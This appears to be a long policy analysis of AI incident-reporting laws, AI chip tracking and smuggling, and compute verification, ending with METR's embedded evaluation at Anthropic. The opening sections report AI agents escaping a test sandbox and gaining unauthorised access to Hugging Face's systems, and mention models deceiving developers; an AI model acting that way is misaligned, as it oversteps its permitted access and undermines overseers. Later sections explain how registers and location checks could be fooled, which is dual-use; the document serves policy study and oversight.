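A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the limited duty to report, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Some limit is sensible, because AI companies receive fraudulent emails and lose laptops like everybody else, and reports about these would take up officials' time without teaching them anything about AI. But a law could leave out such incidents and still cover the Hugging Face case, for example by requiring a report when a developer's own model gains access to somebody else's systems without permission.

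Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders too have publicly called on California to strengthen SB 53. They had opposed SB 1047, an earlier state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

He may be right. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it did, much as they might dispute the last condition in SB 53.

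New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, had a similar trigger. It covered stolen model weights and autonomous behaviour if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In March 2026, less than four months before Hugging Face announced the breach, an amendment replaced this trigger with California's four categories. The amendment gave companies a single definition across the states, but it removed a rule that would have covered some thefts of model weights before anyone was hurt.

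Arnold and Llerena make the fullest case for requiring reports before harm occurs. A duty to report only after deaths or enormous damage gives the government information it would get from the news anyway. Officials also often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to a growing danger, until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. The NRC's eight-hour rule for reactors avoids this problem because it covers near misses.

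They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no one is harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety or security. They think a broad duty to report would be easy to comply with because the state laws require so little information, and that the current narrow categories would suit more demanding reports.

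A company may find it hard to judge what counts as "unexpected", and it has an incentive to classify events as expected so that it doesn't have to report them. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency define reportable events by regulation and revise the definitions as people learn more. A published list of concrete events would be easier to obey and enforce than a general duty to report unexpected ones. New York's law gives its new office some power to make rules, so New York may be the first state able to try this.

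Wider reporting could also lead developers to carry out fewer or less rigorous risk assessments, because they would have to report whatever they found. Arnold and Llerena would counter this with minimum standards for the assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They would also allow periodic reports for less urgent events. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account after it has dealt with the problem.

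The state laws do little to protect companies that report. They exempt reports from public-records requests, but they do not offer the kind of waiver that pilots receive from the FAA. A report might show that a large developer has failed to follow its own published safety framework, a violation that carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report. A company unsure whether an incident qualifies therefore has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

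Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have complied with a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer:

- How hard was the sandbox to escape, and what instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How did OpenAI detect the attack, and how long did it take to stop it?
- Had there been similar incidents before?
- How quickly did OpenAI warn Hugging Face?
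- What will change before testing resumes?

They want agencies to have the power to investigate, since nobody can write a form that anticipates every question.

Reports also have to reach someone who can use them. California's and Illinois's laws allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but do not extend this permission to the regular summaries of risks from internal use. New York's law allows officials to share both. Arnold and Llerena think the restrictions make little sense, because those summaries are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security. They also point out that the EU's AI Act allows EU authorities to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so the American government might learn about an American company's incident from European authorities.

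### Reform after the attack

California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Among other things, Newsom asked the agency to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently disclosed. He went further than his emergency office had in August, because he treated the omission of such incidents as a possible defect in the law.

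The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also require companies to prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Other proposals include state safety standards, independent testing, and a power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The legislature would have to amend SB 53 before developers had to report more such incidents.

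In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) also says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law failed in the Hugging Face case, because the evidence lawmakers are acting on came from a victim's announcement and a company's voluntary disclosures.

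California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack. He can demand documents that METR and Redwood agreed not to seek, and only he can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The investigation can also examine whether OpenAI broke other parts of the law, such as the duty to follow its own safety framework, even if it had no duty to report the incident.

The federal government has made less progress. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but got little, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law that has yet to take effect, is a poor substitute because it would require reports only from organisations that suffer an attack and belong to a critical infrastructure sector. If the federal government adopted an equivalent reporting rule, all three state laws would let developers report under that rule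 instead.

The number of incidents that developers have reported under SB 53 is not public. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. California's emergency office must produce annual summaries of the reports it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. It must leave out company names and trade secrets, so a low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred or that most did not meet the law's definition.

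## Can counting chips stand in for counting AI models?

A law on incident reporting is little use against a developer who works in secret or a thief who has copied a model. Both still need chips to run the model, and chips are much easier to track than files. American lawmakers therefore want to track chips after export. Tracking would do little to stop somebody who needs eight chips, but it could work fairly well against somebody who needs tens of thousands.

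### A register of chips

AI chips have several properties that suit material accounting. They are rivalrous, meaning that one party's use of a chip limits everyone else's, and each has its own serial number. They are also expensive, which gives owners their own reasons to keep count. One importer's 136,000 Nvidia chips came in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip. Few firms make the chips, so a government could start its accounts at a handful of factories. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023.

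The United States has no such register. Another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, proposed something close to one (CNAS, 2025). Exporters would notify the Commerce Department of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. A full register would track each chip from manufacture to disposal.

| Event | Entry in the register | How a cheat could falsify it |
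|---|---|---|
| Production | The factory lists each chip's serial number and model | Order chips through a front company |
| Sale | The seller names the buyer and the destination | Buy through a shell company |
| Transfer | Both sides report the change of owner | Sell the chip on and report nothing |
| Installation | The owner gives the site and the server | Put the chip's label on a dummy |
| Failure | The owner reports the chip broken | Report a working chip as broken |
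| Disposal | A witness confirms the destruction | Destroy a different chip |

The transfer entries matter most, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

Since chips are separate items, MUF should be zero. The importer mentioned above, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, shows what a gap looks like. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by an AI research group, quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. If the company had recorded no sales,

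MUF = 0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

More than a third of the chips are unaccounted for. They may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China. With a register, investigators would at least have the 50,000 serial numbers and the name of the last owner.

An obvious way to hide a theft of chips is to report them as broken. Suppose 3% of a company's 100,000 chips fail each year. If the company sells 1,000 working chips to a smuggler and reports 4,000 failures instead of 3,000, its accounts still balance. A dishonest nuclear operator can hide missing material in the same way by overstating its waste. The remedy is to make owners return failed chips to the manufacturer, which can read the serial numbers.

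A register also depends on knowing who the factory's customers are. According to CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register might have listed them all under the wrong owner.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about enforcement published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in October 2026, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The interview does not name the source, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, which has a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

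Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed roughly 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips.

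Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI also expressed its results in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

The agreement between the two methods deserves limited weight because both have very wide ranges. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that journalists and officials have detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Before any reduction for false allegations, 157,000 detected chips would imply a total of about 196,000 if 80% were detected and 1.57 million if 10% were. The second method takes much of its input from an earlier CNAS estimate, so Epoch AI's and CNAS's figures do not independently confirm each other.

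Documented cases are more certain but smaller. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the indictment, they allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These records show that restricted chips reach China but give little indication of the total.

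In May 2025 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. It uses trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS completed about 1,500 of these checks in fiscal year 2023, but they covered every kind of controlled product, not just chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) blames the bureau's difficulties largely on a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar thinks this would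 still be too little.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Location verification could tell BIS which buyers to visit. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place, called a landmark. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

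A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the computer that queried it. Congestion, indirect cables and the chip's own processing time can only lengthen the delay, so a smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make a chip more than 1,000 km away reply in 10 milliseconds.

Whether a 1,000 km limit is precise enough depends on where the landmark is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out China, which is much farther away than that, but the same reply to a server in Hanoi does not, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. To rule out China from Hanoi alone, the chip would have to reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification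 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so timing cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Verifiers can get a narrower estimate by assuming that a signal travels at its usual internet speed, which is well below the physical limit for fibre. But *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from IAPS, the think tank that published Avellar's report, warns that a well-equipped adversary could use an uncongested private fibre line to send the signal faster than the verifier expects, making the chip seem closer than it is. The fibre limit is harder to beat, though a chain of radio links could do it, since radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond.

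The chip also has to prove its identity. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Each chip therefore needs a secret cryptographic key:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the register and records the delay.

The number has to be new each time so that nobody can record a reply and reuse it later. If the computer in Singapore forwards the number to Shenzhen for signing, the extra distance makes the reply late.

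All this fails if somebody extracts the key, because a computer in Singapore could then sign in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel think an adversary who has the chip in hand could do this. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. Nobody has yet shown that it works on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to fool it.

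A successful check proves that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment. It does not show who is using the chip or where the chip will be next week. Timing also cannot locate a chip that does not respond, which may be broken, in storage, in a data centre with no internet connection, or in China. A missing response is useful only if a register shows which chips should be responding and an inspector can go and look for those that are not.

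IAPS also considered satellite positioning, which is far more precise, but the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

### Sending inspectors instead

If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 299 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The chance that all 299 are present is about 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Inspectors need to read each serial number electronically, since a smuggler can move a label to another device.

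Inspectors may have to visit many sites to check 299 chips. If the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 200 sites, a random sample of 299 would take inspectors to about 155 of them, equal to a tenth of the end-use checks that BIS carried out for all products in 2023. Counting every chip at fewer sites is much less effective, because smugglers may take a whole shipment. If all the missing chips came from two sites, inspectors who picked 20 sites at random would have only a 19% chance of visiting at least one of them.

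In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared inspections with other methods. It judged each method on its accuracy, its security, whether outsiders could verify the result, and whether they could repeat it. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, chips sent in by post, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security. In a video inspection, for example, Avellar says an owner could use AI to generate a false picture of a data centre.

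CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. CSET therefore recommends a timing system, with a few inspections to follow up suspicious results.

The result is plausible, because a landmark can query thousands of chips without anyone having to travel. But the use of 10 million scenarios is not itself strong evidence. The scenarios test different values of the inputs, and if the model is wrong about how smugglers would respond, it may be wrong in all of them. CSET admits that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and trouble would deter.

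Cost estimates also vary. CSET, whose system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-based timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That may be enough for a basic system, but probably not for one that includes follow-up visits and can withstand determined smugglers.

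### The Chip Security Act and the November rule

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that either location checks or stock checks cover exported advanced AI chips. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects were good, but as of 5 December it was not yet law.

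A House committee's version from March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Timing is only one of the permitted methods, and a company could instead rely on "periodic on-site audits or inventories" if the department allowed it. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. The criticism is sound, although Rehman is not a lawyer, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to fill the gaps, just as a nuclear operator could refill containers before a planned inspection.

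*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department separately issued a rule on 16 November restricting the supply of AI chips to overseas data centres. The rule is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in data centres elsewhere. Suppliers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences because the department thinks chips are more likely to leak from those countries. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licences. The rule improves the records made at the time of sale, but it does not replace checks on where the chips are afterwards.

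Two weeks later Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its own software for confirming a chip's identity and location. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two most recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it could not check many of the chips already abroad.

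### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fair, since nobody has run such a system on this scale, but "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Nvidia's decision to impose its own software on customers is better evidence that tracking is feasible, although software that customers run willingly doesn't have to withstand as much tampering.

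Nvidia has also said its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill bars any requirement for a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. That answers the fear that Washington could use this law to switch off a customer's data centre, but a later law could build on the same system. Customers have some reason to worry about this, because IAPS's paper discusses chips that stop working when nobody can verify their location.

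Security specialists make a more technical objection. CSET's design would use a protected area of the chip that holds its identity keys and shields data from the rest of the computer. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that connecting this area to a network would give attackers a new way in. Attackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or interfere with the delays.

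An attack on the servers would mostly cause missing or late replies, which would waste inspectors' time but not expose anybody's data. A flaw in the protected area would be worse, because it could affect every chip of that type. The Act's supporters note that owners of sensitive or offline data centres could choose on-site audits instead. This option suits a few military or medical sites, but if many owners choose it, the system loses its main advantage, low cost.

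Privacy is a smaller problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that timing a chip's reply does not reveal its exact location or the data it is processing. The full register would be more sensitive than any single reply, because it would show where each company was adding computing power. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, which would at least keep this information from competitors.

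### What a perfect count would miss

A chip register needs an equivalent of the significant quantity used for plutonium, and the right figure depends on what the chips are for. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that, so about 32,000 of them would need three months to complete a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years. A system that can detect the loss of 1,000 chips from any one owner is therefore accurate enough to warn of a secret training run on this scale, unless the developer collects fewer than 1,000 from each of dozens of owners.

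Regulators would have to keep revising the number of missing chips they treat as serious, whereas the figure for plutonium has been 8 kg for decades. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If they halved the requirement every year, the number would fall from 32,000 chips to 4,000 after three years. Newer chips are also more powerful. Epoch AI counts the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

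Rented computing is a larger gap. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every chip will still be where the register lists it. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because, when it published in April 2026, American rules generally allowed them. The November rule and another part of the defence bill are meant to restrict such rentals, but to enforce either one, officials need to know who the customers are and what they are doing with the chips. They can't learn this from a serial number or a timed reply.

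An American register would also miss chips made elsewhere. If smuggled chips are about a third of China's AI computing power, the other two-thirds came from legal imports and domestic production. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. China could keep a register of its own chips under an international agreement. Avellar suggests that methods developed for export controls could later help to verify such an agreement. Without one, better tracking of American chips gives Chinese buyers another reason to prefer Huawei's.

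Small numbers of chips are the hardest problem for chip counting. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in a single server, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Someone who stole such a model, or downloaded an open-weight one, could run it on that server. Inspectors would have to check about 31,000 chips out of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing that eight were missing. Smaller models can run on a single chip or an ordinary laptop, which no export register would cover.

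## Can outsiders check what an AI developer trains and runs?

Inspectors can check a chip's serial number and confirm that it is in its registered rack, but neither check shows whether the chip is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. To find out, an outsider has to examine the computation, either with machines that check samples of it or by sending people to work inside the company. Engineers have built many of the parts for machine checks but no complete system. Outside researchers worked inside Anthropic in 2026 and are starting at OpenAI, on terms that the companies agreed to and can largely control.

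### Compute accounting

The simplest check is to account for computation the way inspectors account for plutonium. A chip can't use the same time for two workloads, so the operations a developer declares should add up to roughly what its chips could have done.

A developer with 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could do 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the verifier assumes they averaged 40% of full speed.

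| Entry | Operations (× 10^25) |
|---|---|
| Training one large model | 1.8 |
| Smaller experiments | 0.4 |
| Answering users | 0.5 |
| Total declared | 2.7 |
| Verifier's estimate of what the chips did | 3.1 |
| Unexplained | 0.4 |

The gap is about 13% of the estimate. A secret training run could explain it, but the gap would almost disappear if the chips averaged 35% of full speed instead of 40%. By comparison, the yearly material balance at a large reprocessing plant has an uncertainty of about 1%, and it can still miss enough plutonium for many bombs.

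The rules for counting operations can make the result even less certain. Suppose the large model has 300 billion parameters (learned numbers) and was trained on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives the 1.8 × 10^25 in the table. But developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Doing this throughout training raises the total to about eight operations per parameter per token, or 2.4 × 10^25. The duplicated work is larger than the unexplained gap, so an honest developer who leaves it out of the count will look suspicious. A developer could also claim recalculation that never happened and use the time for something else. Crashes cause a similar problem, because a run that restarts from its last saved copy repeats all the work done since that copy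 was made.

Negotiators would also have to decide how to count operations on less precise numbers, which an H100 can do about twice as fast, and whether a small model's total should include the work of a larger model that wrote its training text. They could settle all this in an annex, but a developer could still label a secret training run as "answering users". The totals would balance, just as a nuclear operator's totals balance when it overstates what is in a container.

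In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore expects totals, or the split between training and use, to be too coarse to reveal covert development. A verifier also couldn't use these figures to check most of the rules that the United States and China might want. Cankaya's examples include reporting every model during and after training, approving models before anyone uses them (even inside the company), and banning uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. To check rules like these, a verifier has to look at individual workloads.

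### Recomputing a random sample

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and published the design as a working draft for other specialists to criticise. The design assumes a worst case in which the operator of the data centre wants to cheat and the verifier wants to steal the operator's model weights and customer data.

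The design depends on hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from its hash. An operator that hands over hashes therefore commits itself to a record without revealing it. A nuclear operator similarly commits itself to a list of containers before inspectors choose which ones to measure.

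1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They calculate hashes of it and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original traffic, along with a list of what it says each part was, such as an answer to a particular request.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers on its own site. This contains at least three separate clusters, so that the operator, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust.
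5. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, then runs the computation again.
6. Software checks whether the workload was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the output broke any rule.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a very short result leaves the site over a cable that both sides can read.

In the fifth step, the fast chips that repeat the calculation never receive the operator's claimed answer, because a compromised chip could return it as its own. A small, simple computer compares the two answers afterwards. The only equipment that both sides have to trust is optical, such as splitters made of two fused glass fibres that copy a signal, and an inspector can examine these under a microscope. The confidential data stay in the building, so the verifier learns the result of the check without seeing them, as in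 managed access at a chemical plant.

The sampling rule for containers also applies here, so if 5% of a training run's segments are false, the verifier needs only about 60 random checks. Shorter segments take less computing to repeat. The three clusters together use about 17% of the original computing to repeat the sample if the run is divided into 1,000 segments, but only 1.8% if it is divided into 10,000.

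A large secret training run would leave many false records, so checking a small sample would probably expose it. Cankaya's hardest case is an operator that uses an approved model for a banned purpose. If one record in a million shows such a use, the verifier needs about three million checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Cankaya expects automated screening to cover millions of workloads a day, so that number may be manageable, but the software also has to recognise a banned purpose. Because the operator keeps the old data, the verifier can recheck it later with better software, and an operator that cheats has to guess what that software will detect.

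Missing data, or data that do not match their hash, count as a failed check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or a machine may have made an error. Suppose the clusters check two million workloads a day and an innocent fault spoils one in a million. The verifier then gets two false alarms a day, and an operator who cheats can hope to pass off a real violation as another false alarm. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the usual faults in advance and agree on how to investigate the rest, but leaves the procedure to others. The dispute over plutonium in the gloveboxes at Tokai suggests that the two sides would find it hard to agree on one.

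Cankaya also argues that the system does not have to be perfect, because a government that cheats on an agreement wants to do so secretly. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If that loss would be ten times the expected gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. The reasoning is sound, but the loss from getting caught is uncertain. North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT after inspectors exposed its false declaration, and it later built nuclear weapons.

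### Working parts and missing ones

No one has demonstrated the whole system. Its parts are at different stages.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices, including 60 that capture and time traffic at Deutsche Börse's exchange in Frankfurt | A tested version for rivals who distrust each other's hardware |
| Exact repetition of a computation | Identical language-model results on several types of Nvidia chip | The same across chips from different makers |
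| Removal of hidden signals from traffic | A reprogrammed network switch, built at Rice University | A version wired permanently into simple circuits |
| Cross-checking between untrusted processors | A prototype with 30 identical processors on one chip | A version with physically different processors |
| Checks on spare memory | Early experiments in wiping memory | Proof that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's |

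Exact repetition is difficult because chips round off after each operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digit, and different chips add in different orders. Verde, the system behind the Nvidia result, fixes the order and uses more precise numbers than AI developers normally do. This makes the results match but slows the chips down.

The memory checks are meant to catch workloads that never send anything past a tap. The verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and later asks for a few pieces of it. If a hidden program has taken over that memory, the machine has to fetch the pieces from another server, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about 0.1. Ordinary timing noise should be small enough for the verifier to notice the difference. But filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling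 their disks takes hours, and the servers can't do their normal work in that time.

Training a model is harder to monitor than running it for users. A few hundred chips can serve users as a self-contained group, so a verifier can monitor them by tapping the relatively slow links to the outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other. The verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the fast internal links, and engineers are still testing whether they can split the signals on those links reliably.

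Cankaya thinks the equipment should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at $34,000 each, the target would be less than $34 million, and ideally less than $3.4 million. The cost of the taps depends on how much traffic flows in and out of an AI data centre, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a team led from Oxford University, similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. Even after the five years, states could only partly verify rules for AI-enabled weapons, because armies will not let a rival examine the weapons in detail.

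The Oxford team's plan requires special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, verified by all sides, where they can run confidential checks. Cankaya's plan needs no shared data centre and avoids equipment that takes years to design, with the aim of installing the system within weeks or months. That estimate covers only the installation of a finished design, while the Oxford team's five years include developing one, so the timelines are closer than they look. Both plans would have little existing verification to build on, since Ansari found that regulators cannot yet independently check even a developer's total.

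### Undeclared data centres

Taps and recomputation cover only the sites a country has declared. They would not cover a secret data centre, just as the IAEA's accounts did not cover Iraq's calutrons.

The data center for a large training run would be hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The 32,000 chips needed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in three months would use about 45 megawatts, the same as 37,000 average American homes. Satellites could photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Harack and colleagues think that such methods, which don't need the cooperation of the state being monitored, can show the broad shape of its investment in computing and power. They reveal little about what the chips are doing.

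A developer could also spread the chips across many sites. With 150 sites, each would have about 213 chips and use 300 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. Links between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, which has so far made training this way inefficient. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this loss of efficiency will become small, so their plans must also cover small data centres. They also assume that developers will keep finding ways to get more from the same computing, which would make smaller sites worth hiding.

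A draft treaty proposed by researchers at MIRI in November 2025 goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared, monitored site. It would also allow challenge inspections for suspected violations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the cluster limit leaves a wide margin of safety. But they use only about as much electricity as 18 homes and no satellite would pick them out, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants to know where to go. The chemical weapons treaty also shows that governments may never use a right to demand inspections.

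### METR at Anthropic

Someone who works beside a developer's engineers can ask what else the company is running, beyond what a network tap records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

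Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

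The first results appeared three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

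Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That right is much broader than the narrow categories announced in October. The work began two months before the announcement, so it may have run under older terms. Later reports will show whether the narrower terms hold. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

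METR also published a finding that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

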